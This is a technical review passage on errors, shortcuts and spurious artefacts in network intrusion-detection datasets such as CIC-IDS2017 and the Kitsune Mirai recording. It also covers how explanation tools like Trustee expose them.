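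For the botnet, the random forest had learned to treat reset packets as a sign of attack. It was detecting connections that the controller had rejected, and would have applied the same rule to other failed connections. In the final version, the absence of resets became an important sign of botnet traffic instead. This rule at least applies to connections that worked, but a lack of resets is hardly specific to botnets. The score of 0.99 may therefore still partly reflect how this particular botnet ran on this testbed.

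The clearest improvement was in how the forest recognised Slowhttptest, an attack tool that keeps a server busy by sending it fragments of web requests at intervals. Relabelling and flow repair removed almost 70% of the class's flows, and its F1 rose only from 0.98 to 0.99. But the forest now used the gaps between packets, which a human analyst would also check for this attack.

### Wrong columns and an unlabelled port scan

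Rosay and colleagues independently examined the same table and found 34 columns with wrong values. They traced such errors to the code of CICFlowMeter versions that the institute released later. For example, the tool swapped the counts of two pairs of flags, counted each flow's first packet twice in the packet-length statistics, and rounded ratios down to whole numbers. It also inferred a packet's protocol from byte patterns, so it misclassified some Address Resolution Protocol packets, which machines use to find each other on a local network, as ordinary internet traffic involving the address 8.0.6.4.

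That address is a convenient warning sign. Rosay and colleagues used it with three others to check further tables made with CICFlowMeter:

- columns for bulk transfers that contain the same value throughout
- flows whose protocol and port numbers are all zero
- flows with two FIN packets that are sometimes labelled benign and sometimes an attack

They found all four signs in all five datasets that the institute had made with the tool, including CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Anyone with the tables can repeat this check without the packets.

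They then wrote a new flow tool and compared seven classifiers on the original data and on their version, LYCOS-IDS2017. The two test sets had the same number of flows from each class, and half the flows in each set were benign. All seven classifiers did better on LYCOS-IDS2017, and the weakest improved most. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with straight boundaries, went from 88.1% accuracy to 96.6%, and its false-positive rate fell from 22.1% to 6.4%. The random forest had little room to improve and went from 99.90% accuracy to 99.96%. The errors had thus exaggerated the advantage of complex methods over simple ones.

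The labels also had a larger gap. The home page lists a port scan on Thursday afternoon, in which an infected Windows machine scanned the other machines on the network, but those flows are labelled benign in the table. One of the dataset's creators told Rosay and colleagues that users should trust the labels where they conflict with the home page, and that the labelling had used an unreleased proprietary program. Rosay and colleagues could not establish which flows were harmless, so they left out the whole afternoon.

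Lanvin and colleagues labelled the scan in a version they released in 2022. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, counted 64,185 scan flows in that version, 18% of Thursday's flows. Under the old label, classifiers learned to treat the scan as normal, and a detector that flagged these flows was scored as raising 64,185 false alarms. The scan now makes up 99.7% of the day's attack flows. Pekar and Jozsa's random forest found 88% of Thursday's attacks in Engelen and colleagues' version and 99.9% in the version with the scan labelled. That increase barely reflects how well it detects the web attacks, which are now a tiny part of the total.

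Lanvin and colleagues had also found duplicated and misordered packets in the recording. Pekar and Jozsa followed their cleaning steps, which use two command-line programs: editcap, which deletes any packet identical to one of the previous 10,000, and reordercap, which sorts the rest by time. Duplicates made up between 3.6% and 6.1% of each day's packets, or 2.6 million over the week, but fewer than 0.1% of packets were out of order.

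A duplicate packet inflates a flow's packet and byte counts and adds a near-zero gap between packets. A misordered packet can produce a negative gap, which is physically impossible. Pekar and Jozsa counted 299,597 negative entries in Monday's original table, 517 in Engelen and colleagues' version and none in Lanvin and colleagues'. Cleaner packets may explain why the last version has none, though Pekar and Jozsa also suggest that someone may have deleted the affected rows.

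### The same tool on a larger network

CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, comes from a much larger testbed that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built on Amazon's cloud with the Communications Security Establishment, a Canadian intelligence agency. The testbed had 50 attacking machines, 420 victim computers and 30 servers. The institute's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes the same processing as for CIC-IDS2017. CICFlowMeter normally ended TCP flows at a FIN packet, and the institute labelled flows by schedule, address, port and protocol.

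Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, examined both datasets and reported many previously undocumented errors in the attacks, columns, documentation and labels. They concluded that these errors cast doubt on the findings of numerous studies. They also reconstructed and corrected the labelling rules, and made them public for the first time. Fraunhofer FKIE, which lists CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in its dataset catalogue, warns that simulation artefacts make some of that dataset's attacks artificially easy to detect.

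The first step in Liu and colleagues' published repair instructions is to delete a stray file from the folder for 2 March 2018. It is a copy of traffic from the day before and would put the same flows in the data twice. The user then repairs and sorts the packet files, runs a corrected CICFlowMeter and applies the new labelling script. Two more scripts restore the faulty labels so researchers can measure the effect of the labels alone. This would help separate the two effects that were mixed in Engelen and colleagues' experiment.

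The repaired 2018 table has about 63 million flows, while the original has 16 million. Campos left it out of a 2026 comparison because it needed too much computing power and storage.

### Rival repairs

The repaired versions of CIC-IDS2017 start from the same packets but differ considerably:

| Version | A TCP flow ends at | Botnet flows | Scripting flows | Thursday port-scan flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
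| Original | first FIN | 1,966 | 652 | none labelled |
| Engelen and colleagues | FIN from both sides, or reset | 738 | 27 | none labelled |
| Rosay and colleagues | first FIN or reset, leftovers deleted | 735 | 661 | afternoon removed |
| Lanvin and colleagues | FIN from both sides, or reset | 738 | 27 | 64,185 |
| Pekar and Jozsa, second version | first FIN or reset | 738 | 27 | 71,262 |

The groups disagree about when a flow should end. Engelen and colleagues follow the TCP specification. Pekar and Jozsa reply that commercial flow meters usually end a flow at the first FIN or reset, so a detector trained on such flows is closer to what a company would use. They made one version of the dataset with this rule and one without it. The version with the rule has 7,963 flows of FTP password guessing, slightly more than the 7,938 in the original table, so it probably contains many of the leftover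 flows that Engelen and colleagues had removed. Whichever rule is better, the flows used to train a detector need to end in the same way as those it receives in operation.

Pekar and Jozsa also found a new fault in the repaired CICFlowMeter. The tool kept adding packets to a flow it had already marked as finished, until the flow timed out or a new connection began. Some flows therefore had more than 100 FIN or reset flags. In Engelen and colleagues' version of Wednesday's traffic, 40,779 flows have more than two resets, and 94% of them are attacks. The original table has no such flows. A classifier could use the reset count as a shortcut, although Pekar and Jozsa found that their random forests seldom gave the flag columns much weight.

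Pekar and Jozsa did not confirm the large gains that earlier groups had reported for repaired data. In one test, a random forest's F1 on Tuesday's attacks rose from 0.87 on the original data to 1.00 on Engelen and colleagues' repaired version. But a forest trained on 15 automatically selected columns scored 0.999 on the original Tuesday data too, so the choice of columns mattered as much as the repair. They conclude that a random forest can learn patterns from badly measured flows almost as easily as from good ones, so a high score is no evidence that the measurements are right.

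Arash Habibi Lashkari, one of the original creators, has since helped make another version at York University in Toronto. The university's *Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CIC-IDS2017)* describes flows extracted from the same packets with a new tool. It presents them as a richer dataset and mentions no errors in the old one. The institute's home page for CIC-IDS2017 recommends the new version but still offers the original tables, and it doesn't mention the errors either.

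These choices make published results difficult to compare, but comparison was already difficult before the repairs. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) collected the class sizes reported in studies of CIC-IDS2017 and found that no two matched, because researchers had merged, downsampled or dropped classes. The amount of data can differ even when studies use the same repaired version. Campos gives 2.8 million flows for Liu and colleagues' version of the 2017 data, while Zaro had 2.1 million after deleting rows with missing or infinite values. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to look for audits of a benchmark before adopting it and to state which version they used. For a fair comparison, they would also need to report the class sizes, how they handled "Attempted" flows, and the scores for each class.

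### The attacks stay the same

All these versions are built from the original packets. Engelen and colleagues could not determine whether the attackers had varied the settings of their tools. If the attackers had not, a detector trained on the data may fail on the same attack with slightly different settings, even if the labels are accurate. Engelen and colleagues recommend that future testbeds use several tools and configurations for each kind of attack.

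More machines do not guarantee variety either. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, all the scheduled attacks except infiltration and the botnet targeted just two servers. McHugh had made a similar complaint about the DARPA data 18 years earlier.

Zaro's study shows how repetitive the repaired data remain. Zaro removed columns such as addresses, ports and times from Liu and colleagues' version, then deleted duplicate flows and flows that appeared under more than one label. This eliminated 384,774 flows, or 18% of the total. It left only 7,695 distinct port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version, and 104 flows from the three web attacks combined. Zaro's four detectors caught nearly every known attack in this reduced dataset but far fewer from families left out of training.

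## Explaining what a model learned: Heartbleed and packet-bit detectors

Engelen and colleagues checked which columns their random forest used most and learned that it recognised the botnet by its rejected connections. A list of columns leaves out the rule that combines them, which makes it hard to design a test that would break the rule. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced Trustee, a program that imitates a trained model with a small decision tree that a network engineer can read. They applied it to seven published models for network tasks and found a weakness, or signs of one, in all seven. They could only use models with public code and data, so the seven are not a representative sample.

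### How Trustee builds a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, and each path through the questions ends in a class. Trustee can build one for any kind of model because it needs only the model's predictions. With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest as a starting point, it works like this:

1. Trustee runs the model on its training data and replaces the true labels with the model's predictions.
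2. It draws a random 30% of the rows, splits them into a training part and a test part, and fits a decision tree to the training part.
3. It finds the test rows on which the tree and the model disagree and adds them to the data again, so that later trees are more likely to get them right.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keeps the tree that imitates the model best.
5. It prunes this tree to the k branches that classify the most rows, with k = 10.
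6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 ten times, compares the ten pruned trees on the same data, and outputs the one that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without that step, the trees mostly made the same decisions, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of the data.

Fidelity measures how well the tree imitates the model. For a classifier, it is an F1 score with the model's predictions in place of the true labels. Suppose a forest flags 100 of 1,000 flows, and the tree flags 98 of those 100 plus 2 others. Precision and recall are both 98%, so fidelity is 0.98. It would still be 0.98 if all 100 of the forest's alerts were false. For a model that outputs a number, such as an anomaly score, Jacobs and colleagues use R², which is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a tree that does no better than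 always predicting the model's average output.

The tree doesn't show which rules are artefacts, so someone who knows the protocols has to read it. If a few columns are enough to classify most flows, or all flows of one attack, the model may be using a shortcut, although the task may also just be easy. The expert can then delete the most important columns and retrain the model. If the score barely drops, many columns probably contain the same accidental signal. The expert can also plot the values of each important column and check whether a real network would produce them. Jacobs and colleagues treat the findings from these checks as suspicions to be confirmed with new or altered data. One confirmed artefact shows that a model can't be trusted, but a model may still be untrustworthy even if its tree has no suspicious rules.

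### Heartbleed

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, lets one machine send another a short "heartbeat" message and ask for it back, to check that the connection still works. The message includes a number giving its length, which servers with the Heartbleed flaw did not check against the data they received. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and the server would fill the rest of its reply from its own memory, which might hold passwords or encryption keys.

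Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on 78 columns of CIC-IDS2017, with 75% of the flows for training and 25% for testing, and reproduced the excellent scores of earlier studies. Because the classes differ so much in size, they then repeated rows of the smaller ones until all classes were equally large, and retrained the forest. Trustee's full tree for this forest had 899 nodes, too many to read. Pruned to three branches, it looked like this:

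| Question | Class if yes | Share of the balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server's largest packet bigger than about 12,000 bytes? | Heartbleed | 7% |
| If not, is the destination port 21 or lower? | Password guessing, file transfer | 7% |
| If not, is the port 22? | Password guessing, remote login | 7% |
| All other flows | Not shown | 79% |

Ports 21 and 22 are the standard ports of the two services under attack, so those rules would also flag ordinary file transfers and remote logins. The Heartbleed rule looks better, because the attacker wants an oversized response and an analyst might well search for one.

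When Jacobs and colleagues removed the packet-size column, the forest could still detect the attack from the total time between the server's packets, which separated Heartbleed from everything else almost as well. The recording showed that the attack tool had never closed its connections between heartbeat messages, so the waiting times added up to unusually large totals. Open connections may also explain why there are so few examples. CICFlowMeter cuts off a flow after 120 seconds, so the dataset's 11 Heartbleed flows could be consecutive pieces of a very small number of connections. A random split would then put pieces of the same connection in both the training and the test set.

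The test set contained only three Heartbleed flows, and the forest's F1 of 1.000 for this class depends on them. A detector that caught half of such attacks would still catch all three one time in eight.

Jacobs and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked data. This greatly shortened the total waiting time and left the size of the largest packet about the same. The forest recognised none of the new flows, so its F1 fell to 0. All 1,000 came from one tool with one changed setting, so missing them amounts to failing on one new variant of the attack, not to 1,000 independent failures. But an attacker can easily close a connection, and a detector that misses the attack when this happens is of little use.

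The result also shows that the tree does not match the forest on the new flows. The tree's first rule uses only the size of the largest packet, which had hardly changed, so the tree should have labelled these flows as Heartbleed, but the forest labelled none of them that way. This is probably because each split in a random forest is chosen from a random subset of the columns. Many of the forest's trees would not have had packet size available at the crucial split and would have used waiting time or something else that long connections affect. The new flows had large packets without long waits. In the original recording the two occurred together, so a tree that used only packet size could match the forest's answers perfectly.

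The reported fidelity of 0.99 could not have revealed this, because Trustee measures fidelity on data from the same recording. The figure also cannot apply to the three-branch tree. With 14 classes of equal size, a tree that identifies only three attacks and groups the rest together will disagree with the forest on most flows.

### A detector that reads single bits

*New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* (Holland, Feamster and colleagues, 2020) introduced nPrint, a tool intended to spare researchers from designing columns by hand. It turns each bit of a packet's headers into its own column, with a value of 1 or 0, or −1 if the packet doesn't contain that bit. A larger system, nPrintML, passes these columns to software that trains more than 50 models and combines the best ones. For intrusion detection, nPrintML reads up to five packets per flow, with 896 columns per packet, for a total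 of 4,480. On CIC-IDS2017 it reached a macro F1 of 0.999.

Holland and colleagues removed the IP addresses before this test but kept the time-to-live. In another experiment on the same recording, they trained nPrintML to recognise operating systems. It distinguished Windows from Ubuntu Linux machines without error, including machines that were not in the training data, because the two systems start the time-to-live at different values. The intrusion detector therefore had access to a field that, by their own results, could reveal the sender's operating system.

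Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the score of 0.999 and ran Trustee on the model. The tree, with a fidelity of 0.999, began with bits of the time-to-live. In CIC-IDS2017 the benign traffic came from machines inside the network and the attacks from outside. Most of the attacks came from one machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, but the flood came from Windows 8.1. Simple arithmetic shows how much two bits can reveal if outside packets have crossed one router before the recording point:

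| Sender | Time-to-live | In binary | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, inside | 64 | 01000000 | 1 | 0 |
| Linux, outside | 63 | 00111111 | 0 | 1 |
| Windows, inside | 128 | 10000000 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows, outside | 127 | 01111111 | 1 | 1 |

The two bits at the top of the tree are the third, which separates inside from outside, and the second, which then separates the Windows flood from the Linux attacks. A detector could use them to sort much of this dataset without any information about what the packets did. (Jacobs and colleagues print the binary forms of 64 and 128 shifted by one place, but the two bits they name fit the table.)

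Deleting the time-to-live did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues blanked out its bits, retrained the model, blanked out the next most important field, and continued until only the TCP options were left. These are settings that the two sides exchange when they open a connection, such as the largest segment a machine will accept. With only these bits, nPrintML still had an F1 of 0.990. Holland and colleagues had found that some option bits also help to identify the operating system, so the model may have been using the same shortcut in a different field. Jacobs and colleagues give the more general explanation that, with thousands of columns and repetitive traffic, some bit will nearly always happen to separate the classes.

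### From the testbed to a campus

Jacobs and colleagues next tried the original nPrintML detector on real traffic. They recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara, before it passed through the campus firewall, and used Suricata to label it. Suricata flagged 1,344 flows as attempted denial-of-service attacks and about 9 million as port scans, from which they drew a random sample. They labelled flows that triggered no alert as benign and sampled those too.

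| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Average | | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.282 |

An average recall of 0.315 is slightly worse than guessing among three equally large classes would give.

Jacobs and colleagues were surprised that the detector caught any port scans, and they found a possible explanation in the tree. When a flow has fewer than five packets, nPrint fills the missing places with −1. Most port scans in Holland and colleagues' version of the data consist of a single packet, so the detector could identify them by a −1 in place of the second packet. On the campus, scanners usually sent a second packet to reset the connection, and the detector missed those scans.

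The score of 0.282 measures agreement with Suricata, the detector that supplied the labels. Some of the "benign" flows may be attacks for which Suricata has no signature, and some of the denial-of-service alerts may be false. Label errors could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why the detector missed all 1,344 suspected attacks. The campus attacks may also have been quite different from those made with the few tools in CIC-IDS2017, in which case a detector without shortcuts might have missed many of them too.

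The test undermines any use of the 0.999 to predict performance on a real network. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that they had not expected the model to work outside the testbed. The test does not show that reading packet bits is a bad idea. Holland and colleagues had offered nPrint as a general way to represent traffic, and nobody retrained it on campus data here.

### Changing the bytes that a tree names

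The Heartbleed test needed new attack traffic, which is often hard to get. Altering the existing data is an easier way to check an explanation. Jacobs and colleagues did this with a neural network that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its reported precision and recall were 99.9% or more.

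Trustee reduced the model to three questions about bytes 43, 47 and 49, with a perfect fidelity of 1.00. These bytes separated the classes because the recordings had different file formats. All the non-VPN recordings contained Ethernet headers, which carry the machines' hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. The same position from byte 40 onwards therefore held different information in the two classes. For example, byte 49 was usually the protocol number in VPN samples and part of a hardware address in non-VPN samples.

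If the network had followed the same rule as the tree, changing those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN samples should have made it misclassify all of them. Jacobs and colleagues tried this and then altered longer stretches:

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference. The tree's rule gives the same answers as the network on the original data, but the network evidently did not need it. This is unsurprising, because a missing header shifts every byte after it, and dozens of other positions contain the same information.

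The longer alterations support the broader diagnosis that the network depended on the start of each file, but they can't show that it had learned only artefacts. The first 128 bytes also include real packet headers and often the start of the content, which may differ between VPN and other traffic for reasons other than artefacts. Scrambled headers are unlike anything in the training data, so even a network that had learned something useful might fail on them. Removing the Ethernet headers from all the samples and retraining would be more informative.

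Other researchers use alterations like these to grade explanations. *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (2025) describes a method that ranks bytes by importance, keeps or removes the top ones, and checks whether the prediction changes. Confusingly, the paper uses "fidelity" to mean the share of predictions that stay the same when only the top bytes remain. An explanation can score well on one kind of fidelity and badly on the other, so readers need to know which kind a study measures.

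### Do explanation methods agree?

Researchers also use explanations to argue that a detector is sound. *UNAD+* (2026) presents a detector for unknown attacks, tested on CIC-IDS2017 and NSL-KDD. It supports the detector by showing that a decision tree imitates one of its components with high fidelity and that the explanations highlight traffic features that make sense. The Heartbleed tree also had high fidelity (0.99) and a top rule that made sense, yet the forest failed on all 1,000 new flows. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem in neural networks that predict numbers, where imitating a network closely doesn't guarantee capturing the task. Some simple models did imitate a network closely but predicted the real data worse than a plain linear model trained on that data.

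An explanation would be more convincing if several independent methods gave it. The two most common alternatives to Trustee explain one prediction at a time. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the columns, using a formula from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a flow, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to those predictions.

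Kumar and Thing (2024) studied how well such methods explain detectors for networks of connected devices, and compared Trustee with SHAP on three of them. They counted the methods as agreeing if every column on the tree's path to "benign" was also among SHAP's top columns for flows on that path. The methods disagreed for two detectors, Kitsune and ENIDrift. They agreed for HorusEye, but that means little, because Trustee's fidelity there was an R² of −1.365, so the tree predicted the detector's output worse than a constant would have. Trustee's fidelity was 0 for a fourth detector, HELAD, and 0.786 for Kitsune, for which Jacobs and colleagues had reported 0.99. Trustee evidently can't imitate every model, and its fidelity depends on the set-up. Users can at least see when the fidelity is low and know to discard the tree.

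The disagreement extends beyond Trustee. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared four explanation methods on four datasets, including NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017, in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They measured the correlation between two explanations' rankings of the columns, from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). The average correlation across 66 pairs of explanations per dataset was between 0.26 and 0.31. Many pairs involved different models, which may have relied on different columns. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed about the same neural network on NSL-KDD, with a correlation of −0.14.

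One reason may be that these methods test the model on flows that could not exist. They change columns separately, so they can produce a flow whose average packet is larger than its largest packet, or one that has TCP flags but doesn't use TCP. A model's outputs for such flows are more or less arbitrary. El-Mahmoud and colleagues modified each method to avoid or repair many impossible inputs. In six cases, standard LIME had picked the same top columns on every run. With the modified version, the average overlap between runs was only 0.575, so the perfect consistency had depended on how LIME generated its inputs. Agreement between methods rose only from 0.22 to 0.37.

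*Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with a formal method that finds a smallest set of columns guaranteed to produce a given prediction. On CIC-IDS2017, the average rank correlation with the formal method's ranking was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. These numbers probably make SHAP and LIME look worse than they are. The formal method ranks all the columns in its set first and all the others second, so even an excellent full ranking could not match it exactly.

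In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) used a more practical test. They took the three columns ranked highest in an explanation of one model and trained a new decision tree on those columns alone. If the columns distinguish attacks in general, the new tree should also do well. To pass, it needed a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.95. This score runs from −1 to 1 and, unlike accuracy, stays low when a model does badly on a small class. Only one of five sets of columns passed on a recording from a 5G testbed, and four of eleven passed on a set of floods from another public dataset. On the floods, the top columns also changed with the explanation method, the model and even the random seed.

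Results on the 5G recording were more consistent. For both decision trees and a linear model, every method and seed tried ranked the same two columns highest, a sequence number and the sender's time-to-live. Neither seems to be a property of an attack, and in CIC-IDS2017 a time-to-live can reveal the sender. The methods may therefore agree because they have all found the same strong artefact.

Explanations can still help researchers find artefacts. Jacobs and colleagues needed only a clue to send them back to the packets, where they discovered the missing Ethernet headers and the connections left open. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used Trustee in this way on classifiers that detect malicious programs. They retrained the classifiers several times on samples with little overlap, ran Trustee each time, and looked up each important feature in the program files by hand.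 About 85% to 90% of the important features were by-products of how the files had been compressed or built, unrelated to malicious behaviour.

An explanation can also match its model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. Such a tree might be far too large to read, and it would have failed on the new Heartbleed flows just as the forest did.

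Subasi and colleagues suggest skipping the complex model. Ordinary decision trees scored above 0.99 on both of their datasets, and they cite similar results on many others, including CIC-IDS2017. A tree can learn an artefact as easily as a forest can, but its rules can be read directly, without a second model to imitate it. Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, the team behind Trustee, still see a case for complex models in their follow-up, *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023). They argue that a tree extracted from a complex model might teach experts a sound strategy they had not thought of, though they did not know of any case in networking where that had happened.

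## A simple rule against a neural network: the Mirai recording

Subasi and colleagues recommended simple models because people can read them. Simple models are also an easy way to test a benchmark. If a rule based on one number does as well as a neural network with 115 inputs, the benchmark results are no reason to prefer the network. Such a rule matched Kitsune, a neural-network detector that had done well on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices.

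### How Kitsune scores a packet

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, describe a detector small enough to run on a cheap router. It needs no labelled attacks, because it learns from a period of traffic that its users assume to be harmless. For each packet it calculates 23 statistics, such as how many packets the sender has sent recently, how large they were and how far apart they came. It calculates these over five time spans, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which gives 115 features. Older packets count for less. A packet from t seconds ago has a weight of 2^(−λt), with a different λ for each time span.

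Kitsune passes these features to autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that tries to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer is narrower than the input, so it can't simply copy the numbers and has to learn how they normally go together. It reproduces familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The anomaly score is the typical size of its mistakes, the root mean squared error (RMSE). For n features x with reconstructions y:

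RMSE = √( [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n )

For example, if the autoencoder receives an invented packet with feature values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 0.08. If it receives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 and returns 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the score is 0.35.

Kitsune sorts related features into small groups and gives each group its own autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes their errors as input, and its own RMSE is the packet's score. The simplest alarm threshold is the highest score from the training period. Splitting the work among 35 small networks let a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer, process about 5,400 packets a second instead of 1,000.

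Kitsune is very sensitive to traffic volume because of how it scales its inputs. It rescales each feature so that the training values run from 0 to 1, and its networks cannot output more than 1. If a device sends ten times as many packets as it ever did in training, a feature that counts packets has a value of about 10, and the error on that feature is at least about 9. A large enough rise in traffic will therefore produce a high score whatever the networks have learned.

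### One infected camera

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks, eight of which they recorded on a network of surveillance cameras. For the ninth, Mirai, they used a separate Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine connected devices, including a thermostat, a baby monitor and two doorbells. They infected one security camera with a real sample of the malware. The Mirai recording lasts 119 minutes and contains 764,137 packets. They trained Kitsune on the first 52 minutes.

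The Kitsune paper did compare Kitsune with four other anomaly detectors and with Suricata. On the Mirai recording, Kitsune achieved a better balance of missed attacks and false alarms than a Gaussian mixture model, a standard statistical method that could go over the data many times. But the four anomaly detectors all received the same 115 features as Kitsune, so the comparison could show which algorithm used those features best, but not whether the task required them.

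### Counting packets

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* supplied the missing comparison in 2022, and Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) repeated it in a shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*. They used the boxplot method, a textbook way to find outliers. It counts the packets on the whole network in a sliding ten-second window and ignores everything else about them. Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles of these counts during a harmless period, and IQR is the distance between them. The limits are:

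lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × IQR

upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

Suppose a quarter of the harmless windows have fewer than 260 packets and a quarter have more than 320. The IQR is then 60, and the limits are 260 − 90 = 170 and 320 + 90 = 410. The rule treats every packet in a window of 290 packets as harmless and every packet in a window of 2,100 as an attack. If an attacker added 50 packets to the window of 290, the rule would treat all 340 as harmless.

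Arp and colleagues measured recall at two false-positive rates. They also measured the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random attack packet higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.001 | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
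| Boxplot rule | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

At the low false-positive rate, Kitsune missed about 12% of the attack packets and the rule missed 0.4%. This difference would hardly matter in practice, because both detectors found the attack and a single alert would be enough to reveal the one outbreak that all these packets belong to. But the result does undermine the case for Kitsune's extra complexity, at least on this recording.

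### Why counting was enough

The attack sharply increased traffic. Jacobs and colleagues report roughly 120,000 packets in the first 70 minutes of the recording and 640,000 in the last 50, a rise from about 29 packets a second to 213. Arp and colleagues expect a real attack to make up only a tiny share of a network's traffic.

The recording also has no packets labelled harmless after the attack begins at minute 74. This helps the boxplot rule a great deal, because every packet in a window has the same label. If testing began at minute 52 and harmless traffic had continued at a steady rate to the end, 45 of the 67 minutes of harmless test traffic would have overlapped with the attack. Flagging every window in those 45 minutes would have given the rule a false-positive rate of about 67%.

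It is unclear why the harmless packets stop. Arp and colleagues suspect that the dataset combines separate observations, but Jacobs and colleagues describe the later part as a mixture of harmless and attack traffic. If they are right, the devices kept working and only the labels changed, as would happen if someone had labelled packets by when they were captured.

Packet volume is a more reasonable clue than the time-to-live values in earlier cases, because a flood does increase traffic. The artefact here is how cleanly volume separates the two classes.

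### Slowing the attack down

Jacobs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. A three-branch decision tree from their program Trustee reproduced Kitsune's scores well (R² = 0.94) using only the sender's recent packet count over two time spans. One of its thresholds was a fading count of 2,700 with λ = 0.01. At a steady rate of r packets a second, such a count settles at r/(λ ln 2), so the threshold corresponds to only about 19 packets a second from one device.

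Jacobs and colleagues then tested this explanation by editing the recording. Much of the attack traffic was a flood of Address Resolution Protocol requests, which the infected devices sent to find others on the local network. The researchers made three versions in which they spaced these requests out to keep the traffic below limits drawn at random from a range of 10–50, 30–70 or 50–90 packets a second. Kitsune's scores fell with the volume of the attack, down to values it also gave harmless traffic.

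This is good evidence that Kitsune relied on volume here, and it doesn't depend on how well the tree imitated the model. But the edit also gave some harmless packets unusually high scores, perhaps because the changed packet counts affected their features too. Nobody ran a slower version of Mirai. An attacker could probably evade Kitsune by scanning more slowly, but the infection would take longer to spread.

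Arp and colleagues tried their rule on only one of the nine recordings, and they don't claim that it would catch Mirai in the wild. Some of the other recordings would probably be much harder for it, such as the one of a hidden wiretap, which mainly changes the timing of packets. Neither team claims that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks.

### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

The Mirai test is one of four case studies in a wider survey. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers that apply machine learning to security, including the one on Kitsune, all from four leading conferences over about ten years. Two reviewers read each paper and a third helped settle disagreements. They looked for ten pitfalls:

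| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers where fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The paper tests only in a laboratory and does not discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The chosen scores hide something that matters in use | 33% |
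| Spurious correlations | Artefacts separate the classes | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Comparisons with other methods are missing or too few | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameters | Settings depend on the test set | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

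Every paper had three or more of these pitfalls, at least in part. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and they often couldn't tell whether a model used artefacts because the paper included no attempt to explain the model's decisions. The 20% figure for spurious correlations may therefore be too low. The papers were chosen as examples and are not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

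Arp and colleagues also sent their findings to 135 of the papers' authors. All 49 who replied accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, and 92% agreed that lab-only evaluations are common.

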